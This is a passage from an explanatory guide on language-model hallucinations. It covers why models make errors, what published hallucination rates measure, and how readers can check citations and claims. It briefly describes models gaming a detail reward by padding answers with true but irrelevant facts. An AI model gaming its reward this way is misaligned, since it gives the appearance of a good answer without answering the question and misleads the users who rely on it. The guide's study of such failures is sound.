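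Longer answers may explain part of the gap for QwQ, which made more supported and more unsupported claims than Qwen. They cannot explain it for DeepSeek-R1, which made fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers trained these models mainly on mathematics and code and neglected factual accuracy.

Reasoning models do not have to make more errors than other models. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart of results on open-ended questions without web search, GPT-4o got 5.6% of claims in biographies wrong. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini got 24.2% and 37.7% wrong, but their successor gpt-5-thinking got 3.7% wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes open-ended factual questions as a particular focus of its training. With web search, the error rate for gpt-5-thinking on biographies fell to 1.0%, according to OpenAI's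 *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. At that rate, an answer with 60 independent claims still has a 45% chance of containing an error.

### Training that rewards detail

Accuracy scores encourage models to guess, and post-training can also encourage them to write more. Developers often use a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes that reward models often favor longer answers even when the extra text adds no substance. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were also systematically longer, but that preference was associated with lower scores on criteria that matter for safety. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that while an older reward model favored wordy answers to school mathematics questions, state-of-the-art ones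 sometimes overcorrected and penalized length.

Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a model for detail increased the number of unsupported claims in its answers. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B with different rewards. The copy rewarded for precision and relevance averaged 29.0 supported and 10.8 unsupported claims per answer. With a strong extra reward for detail, the averages rose to 44.2 supported and 17.0 unsupported claims. Precision fell only slightly, from 68.1% to 67.0%, but someone checking an answer now had about six more unsupported claims to find.

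Rewarding a model for avoiding errors can make its answers shorter. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the main part of its reward only when every claim in an answer was supported. On LongFact, the share of answers with no errors rose from 38% to 73%, but the average number of claims fell from 22.6 to 14.7, even though the reward also penalized answers with little detail. To discourage this loss of detail, *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) adds a reward for covering a list of key points written for each question.

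A model rewarded for accurate detail can also raise its score by adding true but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" called him an immigration attorney and then listed many facts about immigration law. Almost all of its claims were true, but hardly any answered the question.

### When length does no harm and brevity does

Some studies have not found longer answers to be less accurate. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues in which longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the models that wrote longer answers to legal questions tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But this correlation is across different models, and the more capable ones may simply write more. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score with about 990 words per answer,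 while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote around 2,320. The experts' reference answers averaged 536 words. Most of the models' extra text was headings, background and points that nobody disputed, so they could often have left it out while losing little.

Very short answers have a different problem. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, runs a benchmark called Phare that includes questions based on satirical news. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. No country has such a plan, but one model named Italy and described a secret agreement between the French and Italian governments.

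Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, gave 17 models 876 questions of this kind in English, French and Spanish. Some prompts asked for a brief answer and others did not mention length. Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant change.

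Dora (2025) suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that a good rebuttal takes space because the model has to point out the false premise, explain the mistake and give the correct information. An answer that accepts the premise can be one word, such as "Italy". This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it against others.

All 17 models are now old, and none was a reasoning model. Newer models still accept false premises. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better than other models at rejecting false claims that users stated openly, but no better when a question only implied one. That comparison did not isolate the effect of brevity.

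These results are consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues, who asked about real people and things and always for at least 100 words. A model has to find more to say in a long answer, but an answer of a few words may leave it no room to correct a false premise in the question. Suppose the rheumatologist asks, "In one line, what target did the Ruritanian guideline's 2023 update set?" The latest edition is from 2021, so there was no 2023 update, but the easiest one-line reply is still a number.

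### Asking for less

The simplest way to get fewer errors is to ask for fewer claims. The rheumatologist's request for an overview could become four questions:

A reader can ask about the Ruritanian Society of Rheumatology's current gout guideline in four separate questions: (1) Which drug does it recommend first for lowering uric acid, at what starting dose, and how often should the dose go up? (2) What uric acid target does it set, and which trial does it cite for that target? (3) Which anti-inflammatory drug does it recommend in the first months of treatment, and for how long? (4) How does it change the treatment for patients with weak kidneys? Each question comes with the same instruction: "Use at most 40 words and name the page of the guideline. If my question assumes something false, say so first. That correction does not count toward the limit."

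The last instruction lets the model reject a false premise, which is a sensible precaution, though none of these experiments tested it. It is also better to ask each question in a separate chat, since the small models that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested did worse when asked five questions at once. Separate chats also keep an error in one answer from carrying over into the next, which can happen in longer conversations.

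Limiting an answer's length matters as much as narrowing its topic. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the least accurate answers were 400 words on a single part of someone's life, with precision as low as 82.5%. A 500-word biography that could draw on the whole life reached 90.5%. "Tell me everything about the dosing of allopurinol" is also a narrow question, but without a length limit the model may run out of reliable facts.

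If each of the four answers contains five claims, the rheumatologist has 20 claims to check instead of 60. At an error rate of 5%, the average number of errors falls from three to one, and the chance of at least one error falls from 95% to 64%. The error rate could also fall, because the model has less space to fill. But it could rise, because the questions are about niche facts that models often get wrong and that the original overview could have left out.

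Shorter answers also cover less. At the same 5% error rate, the long overview has 57 correct claims and the four short answers have 19, so the rheumatologist gives up 38 correct claims to avoid two wrong ones. Many of the 38 would be things a rheumatologist already knows. Others could be useful, such as a second drug for patients who cannot take allopurinol, or a foreign guideline that sets a different target. The four short answers will leave these out, with no sign that they are missing.

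Writing the four questions takes some knowledge of gout treatment. Someone without that knowledge could first ask for a list of the ten decisions that a gout guideline has to cover, in a few words each and without doses, figures or citations. The list can still leave out something important, but it contains few details to get wrong, and they can compare it with the guideline's table of contents in a few minutes before choosing what to ask next.

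## How to read published hallucination rates

Published hallucination rates for GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, run from about 1% to 81%. On LongFact, the reasoning version got 1.1% to 1.4% of claims wrong, according to a chart from OpenAI. On HalluHard, Fan and colleagues measured 64.8%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a benchmark of short factual questions, reported 81%. The model used reasoning and had no web access in all three tests, so neither explains the gap. But the tests use different questions and judges, and each percentage is a share of something different.

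| Test | What the model has to do | What the rate is a share of | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Write long answers on well-documented topics | Claims | 1.1–1.4% |
| FActScore | Write biographies | Claims | 3.7% |
| HalluHard | Answer open-ended questions and cite sources | Cited claims (for coding, whole answers) | 64.8% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer hard short questions or abstain | Questions it did not get right | 81% |

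### Short questions with one answer

AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures what a model can recall without documents or tools. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues checked that the questions were difficult by trying them on leading models. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

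A second model grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain, the grader records no attempt. The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model got right:

> hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

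On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 46. It therefore got 22% of all questions wrong. It failed to get 32% right, so its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. Accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 137% here, which is possible only because they are shares of different totals. To convert a rate of this kind:

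> share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

At 68% accuracy and a 70% rate, for example, the result is 0.32 × 0.7, or about 22%. A user reading an answer needs a third figure, how often the model is wrong when it does answer. The table below gives this figure, calculated from correct and incorrect answers only, ignoring partly correct ones. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were tested on the original version of the test, and the other two on version 1.1.

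| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Haiku's hallucination rate is far below Fable's, yet both models got about 22% of their questions wrong. Haiku's rate is lower because it abstained often, but when it answered, it was wrong more often than right.

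Among the late-2026 models, knowing a lot and being willing to abstain are clearly separate abilities. For every 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, which is surely true of drug doses. GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but its hallucination rate is 59%. The lowest rate on version 1.1 is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On the previous version, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that never answered would score 0%, so a low rate means little unless the model's accuracy is also known.

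Rates from different versions of the test are not comparable either. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, and added new ones. The test now has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Removing a question that a model answers correctly lowers the model's accuracy but doesn't change its hallucination rate, while adding a question can change both. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% on the old version and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 59% on the new one, but this difference does not show that OpenAI's newer model guesses more.

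Kalai and colleagues' criticism that benchmarks reward guessing applies less to AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis's overall index of model intelligence gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%. For a model with Carbon's scores, a guess raises the index on average only if its chance of being right is nearly 60% or higher.

### Long answers with citations

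A hallucination rate from short questions does not carry over to an overview, in which a model makes dozens of claims that nobody asked for individually. The HalluHard benchmark, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, is closer to the rheumatologist's request. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. The medical questions come from guidelines that were public before 2023. Another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

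To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations and sampled five claims from each answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model and field. They then checked each claim automatically:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a source. It skips claims without one.
2. A planning model writes search queries, looks at the results and decides whether it has enough evidence. It can search up to five times.
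3. The software downloads the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant passages.
4. A judge, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If the judge cannot decide, a model that searches the web by itself takes over.

Coding answers rarely cite anything, so a judge reads each one as a whole. The judge marks an answer as hallucinated if any part of it installs, imports or calls something that does not exist, such as a "read_jsonl" function in the Python library pandas.

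| Hallucination rate (%) | Medical | Research | Legal | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.2 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 74.0 | 75.3 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 48.8 | 52.6 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

The averages are hard to interpret because three of the fields count claims and the fourth counts whole answers, so the columns for each field are more useful. Web search cut the medical rate for Opus 4.5 by about two thirds, but it slightly raised the coding rate for Opus 4.5 and the legal rate for GPT-5.2. Within each model family, larger and newer models generally hallucinated less. The newest models in the paper date from December 2025, so models from late 2026 may well have lower rates.

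If each of the 20 citations in the gout overview is attached to one claim, about six of those claims would fail at Opus 4.5's medical rate with web search. The other 40 claims have no citation, and HalluHard does not cover such claims.

### What goes wrong in the cited claims

Subtracting the reference failures from all the hallucinated claims leaves those that correctly cite a real source which does not support them. For research questions, that gives:

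| Share of claims (%) | All hallucinated | Reference failure | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 75.3 | 28.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 52.6 | 6.4 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.6 | 7.0 | 22.6 |

Web search removed most of the wrong or invented references for both models, but for GPT-5.2 it barely changed the share of claims that misreport a real source. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. They found that Claude Opus cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 found more research papers. Part of Claude Opus's lower rate may therefore come from using sources that were easier to read.

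In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues suspect that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since they see the whole conversation each time they answer. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answers appeared again later. This gives the idea some support, but most of the wrong references did not reappear. Rates may also have risen because follow-up questions asked for finer details than the opening ones.

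The coding rate moved in the opposite direction. A coding conversation tends to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or finding out why a query is slow. Fan and colleagues think narrower problems leave less room for creative but wrong code. This fits the advice to ask narrow questions, although the experiment did not separate the effect of narrowing from the effect of having more turns.

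Extra reasoning had mixed effects. On legal questions, the rate for GPT-5.2 was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, but it cited more distinct references as effort increased, from 734 to 1,073. The benchmark samples at most five claims from an answer, so an answer with 60 claims has no more influence on the rate than one with ten. The rate therefore does not measure how many errors a reader would have to find in the longer answer.

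Fan and colleagues also ran a separate test with 350 short questions to see when models guess. In two of its fields, art and research, some questions were about real but obscure items and others were about invented ones. One question was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another was about which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, an invented work. Models often abstained on the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones, probably because obscure works appear a few times in the training data, which gives the model some chance of guessing right. A benchmark that used only invented items would therefore make models look more cautious about niche facts than they are.

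### Why some tests give rates near 1%

LongFact covers subjects that many web pages describe, and Fan and colleagues cite GPT-5's hallucination rate of about 1% as a sign that the test has become too easy. SimpleQA has the same problem when models can search the web. GPT-5 with reasoning and search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, so there is little room left to improve.

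The topic greatly affects the hallucination rate, even when the model and the unit stay the same. OpenAI's chart covers seven models on two LongFact sets, one about concepts and one about objects, and on FActScore biographies. All seven had their lowest rate on concepts and their highest on biographies. The rates for o4-mini were 2.3% on concepts, 9.6% on objects and 37.7% on biographies, and a company could truthfully quote any of the three.

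Most evaluations of long answers use a checker called SAFE, which accepts a claim if Google search results support it. HalluHard is stricter and also requires the answer to correctly cite a source that supports the claim. If the gout overview gives the correct uric acid target but cites the wrong edition of the guideline, the claim passes SAFE but fails HalluHard's check. A rate of 85.6% on medical questions therefore does not mean that 85.6% of the medical statements were false.

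### The changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, in a post that included a hallucination rate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, an article for Fortune, compared archived copies of the post. The rate was 4.2% at both 2:23 p.m. and 3:11 p.m. By 5:20 p.m., when most people could finally open the page, it was 2%, and the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. A day later, both rates were back at their original values.

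OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimates. According to a disclaimer on the post, scores are "the maximum at any effort", so they may come from an effort setting that a user has not chosen.

The figures come from an internal OpenAI benchmark, and outsiders know little about what it measures. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the model's system card, which should explain the tests, has "barely any details about the evaluation" and doesn't give the number of test items.

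The number of items matters for OpenAI's explanation. With 200 independent items, a measured rate of 4.2% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points either way, so a drop to 2% could easily be noise. With 2,000 items, the margin is about 0.9 points, and the same drop would need another cause.

On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for the model on AA-Omniscience, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with accuracy four points higher. These rates are very different from OpenAI's, but both tests show a large improvement over the previous model. This agreement is better evidence than either percentage alone and a good reason to prefer Astra to Sol for factual questions. It does not help the rheumatologist estimate how many of the 60 claims are wrong.

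### Who decides what counts as an error

Every rate also depends on the judge. Fan and colleagues compared their automatic judge with the two postgraduates who checked ten answers by hand. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content decisions. The automatic judge matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content decisions. SAFE, which reads search snippets instead of full documents, matched it on 94.0% and 81.8%. On 100 legal claims, HalluHard's judge matched a human annotator on 94% of references and 86% of content decisions.

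Many of the disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected one reference that a human annotator had accepted, because the model gave the article's pages as 637 to 644 instead of 637 to 645. In another case, a model attributed teaching advice to a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge rejected the claim because the questions are not in the book, while another automatic judge accepted them as illustrations of Dweck's ideas.

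Judging errors distort low rates much more than high ones. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims and misses 10% of bad ones. If 60% of the claims are actually bad, the measured rate is 56%, which is close to the true one. If only 2% are bad, the measured rate is 6.7%, and most of the rejected claims are sound. How far a published rate of 1% or 2% can be trusted therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that the judge almost never rejects a sound claim.

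Valjakka and colleagues studied this problem with 900 human-labelled answers from three small open models, each of which answered the same 300 questions from three existing datasets. Two annotators agreed well on a sample of 300 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All the automated methods agreed with the human labels substantially less than the annotators agreed with each other.

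Some of that disagreement came from the judges' instructions rather than from weak judges. When Valjakka and colleagues replaced a prompt based on the faithfulness rule with one about factual correctness, agreement with people improved for most combinations of judge and model. The same judge can produce different hallucination rates for the same answers, depending on its prompt.

Other studies use no judge and measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues list studies that count an answer as correct if its overlap score is above 0.3 and others that require 0.5, so an answer scoring 0.4 counts as a hallucination in some studies and as correct in others.

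In their human labels, the hallucination rate varied more with the questions than with the model. It ranged from 38.0% to 51.0% across the three models, and from 30.3% to 72.3% across the three datasets.

The model that grades a benchmark can change while the benchmark's name stays the same. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade several of its tests, and overall scores rose slightly because the grading had improved.

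### Questions to ask about a quoted rate

Suppose a company tells the rheumatologist that its chatbot "hallucinates only 3% of the time". The reply should include some questions:

- **Three percent of what?** If it is 3% of claims, an overview with 60 claims has 1.8 errors on average. If it is 3% of answers, then 97 overviews in 100 have none. If it is 3% of the questions that the model failed to get right, the figure needs the accuracy next to it.
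- **What were the questions about?** A rate for famous people and common diseases will be too low for a minor society's guideline.
- **Did the model have web search, and how hard was it set to think?** The rheumatologist may be using a cheaper setting than the one in the test.
- **What counted as an error?** A test that looks only for false statements will pass a true statement with an invented citation. A test of citations may ignore statements that have none.
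- **How often did the model decline to answer?** In a long overview, the equivalent is how much it left out.
- **Who judged the answers, and how often did people agree with the judge?** For a rate as low as 3%, the company should also know how many of the rejected claims turned out to be right.
- **How many items were in the test, and when did the company run it?** If the answer key is public, newer models may have learned it in training.

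## How to find errors in a subject you do not know

Even an accurate hallucination rate does not identify which claims in an answer are wrong. A rheumatologist reading the gout overview would probably notice an odd dosing interval. A gout patient with no medical training who received the same 60 claims and 20 citations would have little to compare the claims with, and would probably judge them by how they read.

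### Cues that mislead

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge answers this way. In their first experiment, 122 adults in the United States each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with an answer and an explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers chose questions on which the models were right 50% to 63% of the time.

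The score was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Participants scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had some information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a confidence level. Longer answers also tend to contain more errors, so length is a particularly bad reason to trust an answer.

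An explanation can also persuade people without informing them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high school graduates eight hard problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek-R1 had solved four of the eight correctly, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. They saw one of five things:

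| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could easily be chance. But people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers whatever they were shown. When participants rated the model's full reasoning as helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct.

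Fluent writing has a similar effect. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the model's replies for accuracy. Across the experiments, 300 people without medical training judged a selection of replies. They rated the model's less accurate replies about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' and often said they would follow the advice. They also found the model's replies easier to understand, though these were about as long as the doctors'.

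In a survey, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the users who had come across hallucinations said they recognized them mainly by poor content quality. Only 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Someone who relies on poor quality to spot hallucinations will miss the ones that read well, and won't know how many they missed.

The evidence on tone is mixed. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, an explanation that began "I am not sure" clearly lowered people's confidence. The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence, and people's estimates became more accurate. But Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found in *But it sounded confident* that tone made little difference when 115 people rated 15 chatbot replies about symptoms such as heartburn and fever. Participants tended to see the chatbot as confident even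 when its wording was tentative. Openly admitting doubt may lower people's confidence more than softer phrasing does.

People in that survey were also better at spotting bad advice. Between 11% and 36% accepted each of the five inaccurate replies, while 62% to 87% accepted each of the ten accurate ones. Most adults know something about heartburn and fever, which probably helped. The result is rough because the researchers decided which replies were accurate without asking a clinician.

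The format in which a false claim appears can make it more believable. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people two true and two false health claims. One of the false claims was that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. On a five-point credibility scale, the false claims averaged 2.17 as an online article, 2.56 as a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 as a forum post. The true claims scored between 3.1 and 3.2 in all three formats. Frequent chatbot users were no more sceptical of the ChatGPT version. The forum's higher score suggests that the conversational format matters more than any special trust in AI, although the forum username also hinted at health expertise.

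Citations are a better cue than any of these, but only if the sources are good. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, but adds that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help. Even claims with working links often fail a fact check, so the patient should treat a citation as a place to start checking. The same study found that inconsistencies in an explanation made people more cautious, so it helps to read an overview once just for contradictions.

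### Does the source exist?

The simplest check is to confirm that each cited source exists, which usually takes a minute or two. The patient searches for the exact title in quotation marks and compares the authors, year and publisher with the citation. The search should lead to the work itself, for example on the website of a journal or medical society. An entry in someone else's reference list isn't enough, because that author may have copied it from a chatbot.

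In the gout overview, this check exposes the invented trial by Harlan and Weiss. Finding nothing does not quite prove that a source is invented, since some older papers and small societies' guidelines are not online. But a 2019 trial important enough to confirm a treatment target should be mentioned somewhere online. The patient can mark the citation as unconfirmed and look for other evidence on the target.

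Confirming that the cited sources exist finds only some of the bad citations. On HalluHard's research questions, reference failures were less than half of the hallucinated claims, and at most about a quarter when the models had web search. The better a model is at finding real sources, the less a reader learns from this check.

### Does the source support the claim?

The next check is to find the passage in the source. Before opening the source, the patient should mark every part of the claim that could be wrong, such as the drug, the amount, the interval, the kind of patient and the strength of the advice. The patient can then use the document's search function to find the right page. Searching the Ruritanian guideline for "weeks" leads to the sentence on raising the dose, which has four weeks where the overview has two. The patient should also read the surrounding paragraph and any notes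 under a table, because they may contain an exception for patients with weak kidneys. If the claim does not appear in the source, it is unsupported, however reasonable it seems.

A Delaware court case shows what happens when someone skips this step. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a letter from the judge to the lawyers on both sides, describes a brief that the plaintiffs filed on January 22, 2026. Five days later, the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to revising the text with a generative AI tool. The lawyer also filed a corrected brief.

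The correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people who manage a company's affairs almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. That case exists, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain the principle. A day after filing the correction, the lawyer wrote to the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

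Someone had to read the *Perconti* decision to find the problem, because confirming that the case exists would not have revealed it. Removing the quotation marks made the problem harder to see, since a paraphrase has no exact wording to search for. The lawyer's legal training did not help because the lawyer had left the citation check to others. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a junior attorney and a paralegal did the checking, and the court later ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

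People without training make the same mistake. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025), the same judge found that some of the authorities cited in a motion by a man representing himself did not support his points. A law firm's summary, Morris James' *An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025), adds that other citations were invented and that the man wrongly insisted he had confirmed them all.

Reading the source catches more errors than any other check in this section, but it takes longer. The two postgraduates who checked answers for HalluHard needed about five minutes per claim. At that speed, the patient would need an hour and 40 minutes to check 20 cited claims, and probably more if the guideline is full of unfamiliar terms. The postgraduates usually agreed about content, which suggests that careful readers can check claims this way outside their own specialty.

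Having the evidence at hand can also make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with retrieved passages or a model's explanation to help them. With that help, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. People without help knew they were mostly guessing and reported low confidence. Taking longer made little difference to accuracy overall. A patient who has found a matching passage should therefore go back to the marked parts of the claim and compare each one with the passage.

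This check can't show that the source itself is right or up to date. It is also weak where the wording has a technical meaning, since an outsider may not notice that "should use" is stronger than "may consider".

### Asking the same question again

Forty of the 60 claims in the overview have no citation. For these, the patient can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. A model should give the same answer each time if it has learned a fact well, but it is likely to give different answers if it is guessing, because its probability is spread over many possible answers.

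SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, applies this idea to whole answers. It has the model answer the same request several times and checks whether the new answers support or contradict the original (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *OpenHalDet*). A claim that the new answers contradict is suspect. Comparing words would not be enough, because two answers can agree in different words.

Semantic entropy deals with that problem by sorting the answers into groups with the same meaning and measuring how spread out they are:

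> entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here each p is the share of answers in one group. Suppose the patient asks five times how often to raise the dose and gets "every two weeks", "fortnightly", "every 14 days", "every four weeks" and "every 28 days". The first three mean the same thing, as do the last two, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.67. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if all five differed. The full method also uses the probability the model gives each answer. Chatbot users usually can't see these probabilities, but counting the answers gives a rough version of the measure.

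Some later methods build on these. SAR gives more weight to answers that are close in meaning to the others, and EigenScore compares the model's internal activity across several answers rather than their text. Li and colleagues tested 16 detection methods, including these four, on 17 datasets with four open models. How well a method worked depended heavily on the task and the model. Methods with access to a model's internals could do better than text-only methods, but not reliably. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label which answers were hallucinated, so its mistakes affect the scores.

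The patient can try the basic idea without special software by opening a new chat for each attempt, with any memory feature turned off so that the model cannot see its earlier answers. The question should not contain the claim. "How often does the Ruritanian guideline raise the allopurinol dose?" is better than "Is it true that the dose goes up every two weeks?" because the second suggests an answer. Asking about all 60 claims five times each would take 300 chats, so it makes sense to use this check only for names, dates and numbers that matter.

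Getting the same answer several times is only weak evidence that it is true, though differing answers are a useful warning. A model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a fact, for example because its training data contain the mistake or because a strong association leads it to the wrong answer. If the model gives the same wrong interval 90% of the time, five attempts have a 59% chance of all producing it. Even when the answers vary, the right one may not be among them, as happened when DeepSeek-V3 counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

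Suppose six of the 60 claims are wrong. The model is guessing at four of them and has a fixed wrong answer for the other two. If the check flags only the four guesses, two of the remaining 56 claims are still wrong. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 3.6%, but you cannot find the last two errors by asking again.

The check also flags some correct answers, so GPT-5's accuracy fell when Kalai and colleagues had it answer twice. If a claim varies between chats, the patient should therefore look it up before deleting it.

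### Looking for independent sources

The patient can also look for evidence beyond what the chatbot supplied. This works for claims without citations and can reveal that a cited source is wrong, but the results depend heavily on how people search. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero summarize research in which looking up a news story to verify it sometimes made people more likely to believe false content, mainly because they relied on low-quality sources. People who reused the article's wording in their searches tended to get worse results and to trust false news more.

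The patient should search for the topic and leave out the answer's own details, because a search for "allopurinol raise dose every two weeks" will tend to bring up pages that mention two weeks, whether or not they are reliable. A search for "Ruritanian Society of Rheumatology gout guideline dosing" is more likely to lead to the guideline. It also helps to decide in advance which sources would settle the matter, such as a national health service, a medical society or the drug's official leaflet. Otherwise the patient may stop at the first page that agrees with the answer.

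Two pages count as independent only if they got their information from different places. If two patient websites cite the 2021 guideline, the patient has found only one source. The AI-written summary at the top of a search page is another model's answer, so it doesn't count as an outside source.

The research on searching covers news and health claims, and it does not measure how many errors people find in chatbot answers this way. Searching works best for facts that several organizations publish separately, such as a common drug's side effects. A niche fact, such as the dosing interval in a small society's guideline, may have only one source, which the patient would then have to read.

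### Asking a different model

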